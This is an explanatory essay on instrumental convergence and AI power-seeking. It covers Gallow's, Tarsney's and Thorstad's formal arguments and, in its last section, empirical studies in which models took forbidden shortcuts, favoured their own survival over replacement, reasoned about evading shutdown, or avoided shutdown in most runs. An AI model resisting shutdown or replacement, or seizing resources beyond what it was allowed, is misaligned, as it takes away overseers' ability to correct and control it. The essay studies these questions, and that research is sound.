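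Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident about what would happen in that model, but he was confident that a resolute Sia would be as likely to prefer one plan to another as the reverse. He also saw two opposing biases. If an early step opens up more choices, more plans begin with it, which makes Sia more likely to take it. But those plans are less predictable, which makes Sia less likely to choose any one of them. He had no idea which effect would be stronger.

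The reader answered that instrumental convergence could hold even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two plans. One plan might make a million small edits, while another improves technology once and then makes 999,999 larger edits. Sia may well be equally likely to prefer either, but almost all the best plans could still begin by improving technology, which is what people mean by instrumental convergence. The reader therefore wanted to apply the 1/n test to first steps rather than to whole plans.

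This is a good objection, and "Take or Wait?" supports it. In any pair of its ten plans, each is equally likely to be better than the other, yet the best plan begins by waiting nine times out of ten. Proposition 3 therefore can't rule out a bias towards gaining technology or resources as a first step.

The reader also changed the model to remove both effects Gallow had mentioned. Sia now knows exactly what every act will do, so no plan leaves anything to chance, and it has the same number of acts available whether or not it improves its technology. An edit moves one number up or down by 0.01 before the improvement and by 0.1 after it. The reader thought improving technology would still have a clear advantage, but conceded that this depended a little on how Sia's desires were drawn.

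### Similar worlds, similar values

Whether Sia is biased towards gaining a technology depends a great deal on whether the values it assigns to different worlds are independent. Suppose Sia can either gain a technology or do without it, and each first step lets it choose between two worlds. If the values of all four worlds are independent and identically distributed, each world has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Sia then gains the technology half the time, so there is no bias. The same holds with a million worlds on each side. Under independence, the wider range of worlds that the technology opens up gives no advantage on average, because two nearly identical worlds are as likely to differ greatly in value as two worlds that have almost nothing in common.

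Now suppose the two worlds that Sia can reach without the technology are near-duplicates, and it values them alike. Having both available is then hardly better than having one. Sia is in effect comparing three values, two of them for worlds it reaches with the technology, so it gains the technology about 2/3 of the time. But between any one plan with the technology and any one without it, Sia is still equally likely to prefer either.

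Between these extremes, the bias grows slowly at first. The table assumes that the values follow bell curves of the same width and that only the two worlds without the technology have correlated values. A correlation of 0 means that these two worlds' values are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they are always equal.

| Correlation between the two values | Probability that Sia gains the technology |
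|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 62% |
| 1 | 67% |

The effect can be much larger with more worlds. If the technology led to ten quite different worlds and doing without it led to ten nearly identical ones, Sia would gain the technology about 10/11 of the time.

Several readers of the draft objected to the independence condition for this sort of reason, and one said that real agents would violate it very strongly. That reader suggested drawing Sia's desires from a Gaussian process, a standard way to generate random functions that can give similar inputs similar values. In that reader's model of edits, this would favor technology, because larger edits reach worlds that are further apart.

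But similarity doesn't always help the means on Bostrom's list. All the worlds that follow a first step share that step, so if Sia hates the delay or disruption of gaining the technology, every world on the technology's side loses value. If the two technology worlds were also near-duplicates, the odds would be even again. Similarity can also weaken Gallow's own bias towards more choices. If the last nine prizes in "Take or Wait?" were copies of one another and Sia valued them alike, it would wait only half the time.

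Anyone who drops the independence assumption also has to say which worlds count as similar. A difference of 0.01 in one number is small to us, but an agent that wanted a prime number of paperclips would care a lot about whether it had 31 or 32. The orthogonality thesis does not guarantee that a machine would group worlds as we do. Still, agents that care about physical quantities, such as the number of paperclips or the area of a painted wall, would value many nearby worlds similarly. For these agents, the critics' assumption is more realistic than Gallow's.

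## Later work on power and catastrophe

Tarsney thinks Gallow exposed a gap in the case for convergence but did not refute it. Nobody had given a general definition of power and proved that agents with unknown goals tend to seek it, so Tarsney tries to do both.

In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree to one of a finite set of outcomes. Each contingency plan gives every outcome some probability, and he calls the resulting distribution a lottery. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Plans can include tossing coins, so an agent that can get either of two lotteries can also get any mixture of them. As in Gallow's model, the agent maximises expected utility and has random desires. Tarsney replaces Gallow's independence assumption with the requirement that swapping the values of any two outcomes leaves a desire function as probable as before.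 He also doesn't require values to be symmetric around a mean.

### Four kinds of power

Tarsney compares four definitions of power. He considers an agent choosing between two branches of a tree, one of which gives it more power under a given definition. Power so defined is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the branch with more power as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. The claim must hold for every distribution of desires that meets his conditions.

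| Definition | Branch A gives more power than branch B when | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | strict |
| Interiority | all of B's lotteries lie inside A's set, away from its edge | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A passes the inclusion test after some relabelling of B's outcomes | weak |
| Permuted interiority | A passes the interiority test after some relabelling of B's outcomes | strict |

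In the inclusion case, suppose B leads to outcome *a*, while A lets the agent choose between *a* and *b*. This has the same structure as the small-world version of Gallow's example about keeping one's desires, so random agents again choose A 3/4 of the time.

Interiority is more demanding. Suppose B gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while A also lets the agent move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that values the outcomes at 0, 0.5 and 1 has an expected value of 0.5 from B and 0.6 from A. It would accept a risk of just under 1/6 of getting the worst outcome in order to reach A, because 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes gains something from A, and so chooses it.

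The permuted definitions measure how much an agent can influence outcomes, regardless of which outcomes those are. Tarsney shows with an example why permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. One branch gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If the first two outcomes swap labels, the first branch's only lottery becomes one of the two on the second branch, so the second branch gives more power. But an agent takes the first branch if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and the second branch if it prefers the second to the first, so the two branches are equally likely to be chosen. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have chosen the second branch anyway. Permuted interiority avoids this problem because room to move in every direction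 also leads some agents to choose a branch when they would otherwise have narrowly preferred the other.

Tarsney uses inclusion and interiority to recover part of Bostrom's list. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, the one that follows if it does nothing. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, then survival gives it more power by inclusion, and usually by interiority as well. Information works in a similar way. An agent that learns something for free can still follow the plan it would have followed in ignorance, so learning never removes a lottery and may add some. (Gallow's agent that gave up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a fact was dealing with an accurate predictor of its choices. Tarsney's trees contain no predictors, because they fix the probability of each chance event in advance.)

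He is more tentative about money, energy and computing power. Judged by interiority, these increase power only if they help with every possible end, which he admits is quite an idealisation. He also concedes that real choices will rarely pass either test, because most acts close off some possibilities that other acts leave open.

### Shared outcomes and relabelled ones

Neither author compares the two models in detail, but the difference between small and grand worlds limits how far Tarsney's results apply to Gallow's agent. Inclusion and interiority both require the two branches to share outcomes. The branches can't share outcomes in a grand-world decision, because each world includes what the agent did. A world in which Sia is alive and idle is therefore a different outcome from one in which Sia is dead. Since Sia may prefer either, Tarsney's argument for survival works only in small worlds.

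The permuted definitions can still apply. In "Take or Wait?", taking leads to one prize and waiting leads to a choice among nine others. Waiting gives more power by permuted inclusion, because relabelling can turn the first prize into one of the nine. That guarantees only that Sia is at least as likely to wait as to take the prize. But Tarsney's condition on swapping values also makes each of the ten prizes equally likely to be the best. If ties are rare enough to ignore, Sia waits 9/10 of the time, even without Gallow's independence assumption.

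Permuted interiority needs an adjustment. A set of lotteries over two outcomes has no interior among lotteries over four, just as a line has no interior in three-dimensional space. "Interior" must mean interior among the lotteries over outcomes that the branch itself can reach. One of Tarsney's examples needs this reading, since one branch offers a choice between two certain outcomes and the other leads to a coin toss between two different ones. If Sia's desires were sampled from a normal distribution, Sia would take the branch with the choice about 70% of the time.

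Dropping the independence assumption does not satisfy the critics who wanted similar worlds to have similar values. If any two outcomes can swap values without changing the probabilities, every pair of outcomes must be equally correlated, so two nearly identical outcomes are no more likely to have similar values than two outcomes with nothing in common.

Tarsney comes closest to discussing grand worlds when he considers an agent that cares about its own acts. Such an agent might be strongly averse to seeking power, so he thinks no kind of power could be absolutely convergent. He expects this possibility to threaten weak and strict convergence less, because someone who knows nothing about the agent should consider an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion.

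### What power cannot rank

Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of branches and be even weakly convergent. In an example with four outcomes, one branch lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. The other branch lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest.

An easily pleased agent values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It gets 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, but only 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 by boosting a good one. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and three at 0. It gets 1/3 by ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 by boosting the good one. Tarsney's conditions allow a population almost entirely of either type, so any ranking of the two branches gives the wrong prediction for one of these populations. Calling the branches equally powerful is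 also wrong, because it predicts even odds of an agent choosing either branch. Both branches score about 0.65 on one measure he considers, which is the highest probability an agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets.

Gallow's stronger assumptions imply even odds that ruling out the worst outcome is better. It is better exactly when the two middle values add up to more than the highest and lowest values do, and a desire function's mirror image reverses that comparison. But this result relies on desires being symmetric around their mean, which excludes populations that are mostly easy or mostly hard to please.

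Tarsney expects convergence to predict more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is worth more to any agent. Nearly absolute power is worth nearly as much, because expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change. In the four-outcome example, absolute power is worth 1 to both agents. Suppose a failed attempt to get it would lead to an outcome worth 0. The hard-to-please agent can otherwise get 1/2 at best, so it would make the attempt if the chance of success were better than even. The easily pleased agent can already get 1, so it would accept no risk of failure.

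Tarsney allows for such exceptions, where an agent's other prospects are already very good or seeking power would mean giving up a lot. He thinks we may learn little from convergence about machines in a world of many strong rivals, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to absolute power. He also accepts that absolute power may be impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough. In grand worlds, an agent that seizes power can't have absolute power, because it can't bring about a world in which it never seized power.

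### From power to catastrophe

An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any toppings another suggested, they all have absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

Thorstad asks how far machines would have to go in seeking power to cause a catastrophe. He starts from Gallow's distinction between being useful and being pursued, and adds a third possibility, pursuit to a catastrophic degree. In this case, a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue things such as power to the point where their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad uses himself as an example of more limited pursuit. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it,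 because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would care so little about such things that they would accept humans losing all control in order to gain power.

He questions whether machines would disempower people just to keep their options open, citing Gallow's doubts that doing so would keep them open. Machines could also value having options without wanting them enough to cause a catastrophe.

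Thorstad also doesn't think it is enough to show that machines will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals people find undesirable. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. He adds that language models understand morality well enough to avoid the crudest mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer may not match how it would act.

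His Dreamland objection concerns a theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry rewards, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. They proved that if the paths left open by one move include a copy of the paths left open by another, with the states relabelled, then at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards favour the first move as the second. Shutdown leaves only one path, so they concluded that agents would tend to avoid it.

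Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favours entering it. Suppose a very patient agent will stay permanently in whichever state it values most, and can choose from three ordinary states and 97 in Dreamland. If its values for the 100 states are drawn independently from the same distribution, it has a 97% chance of entering Dreamland.

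Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then designers could make a machine safe by offering it Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but he points out that anyone who makes it gives up the method of counting states. If a huge network is no more attractive than a single shutdown state, then we learn little about whether an agent will avoid shutdown by noting that it is a single state.

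This is a good objection to counting, and it also applies to Tarsney's permuted definitions and to Gallow's bias towards more choices, which treat near-duplicates as separate options. It is less effective against the view that variety matters. If the agent values all 97 Dreamland states alike, it is in effect comparing four values, so it chooses an ordinary state 75% of the time and still tends to avoid Dreamland, which is very like shutdown.

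Tarsney says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. But he does not claim that real machines will have random goals, and Thorstad's bank example depends on an agent whose values are far from random.

### Evidence from existing AI systems

Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything. Researchers can't observe a language model's goals directly, but they have begun to measure whether models seek resources or resist shutdown.

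Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine's scheduled shutdown. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's resources or interfering with the shutdown. The researchers wrote eight versions of each task and ran each version three times per model, for 1,680 runs in total. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two of the eight versions allowed the shortcut, so this figure is not a rate of rule-breaking. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut.

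In the basic version, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, the number rose to 37 of 210. Saying that success was critical made no difference. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it about 8% of the time if it helped with the task and about 0.5% if it didn't. Usefulness therefore seems to affect what models do. But they usually left the shortcut alone even when it was the only way to finish, so a model can be unlikely to pursue a means that its assigned goal requires. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. They chose tasks in which the shortcut usually helped, so the results can't show that it would help with most goals.

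In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own survival. They gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better on average. Each model made every decision twice, once as the current system and once as its replacement. The rate at which a model favoured itself both times ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and was above 40% for 13 of the models.

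The prompt also affected the rate, which fell from 76.6% to 32.1% for one Qwen model when it was told to accept replacement. Since the prompt assigns the role, a high rate might reflect a model arguing for whichever side it was given. A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement either. In a related test with real benchmark scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores, which Migliarini and colleagues suggest may be excessive deference.

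*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* follows one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 stages of training. At each stage the researchers gave it the same 76 prompts, and another model judged whether its answers showed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. Such reasoning appeared in 25.0% of answers after training on example answers and 38.2% after training on preferred answers. The rate peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, and fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end. The early peak is the least certain part of the result, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers there, compared with 88% at the final stage.

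These differences suggest that training can greatly change how often a model shows such behaviour, and not always in the same direction. They are less informative about random goals, because a direct test of Gallow's model would need many equally capable agents with randomly assigned final goals, and none of these experiments has them. The OLMo study also measured what a model wrote, so the final drop could mean that the model had become less inclined to resist shutdown or only less likely to express such reasoning.

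Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers what this kind of evidence can show about catastrophe, and how much. His main example is an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

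Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He denies that we can learn much from the maths experiment about situations in which continuing to run would cause a catastrophe, because nothing in the task was harmful and the models had been told to finish it. That limit is reasonable, but by the same standard, low rates in harmless office tasks give little assurance about a more capable system with a real chance of seizing power.
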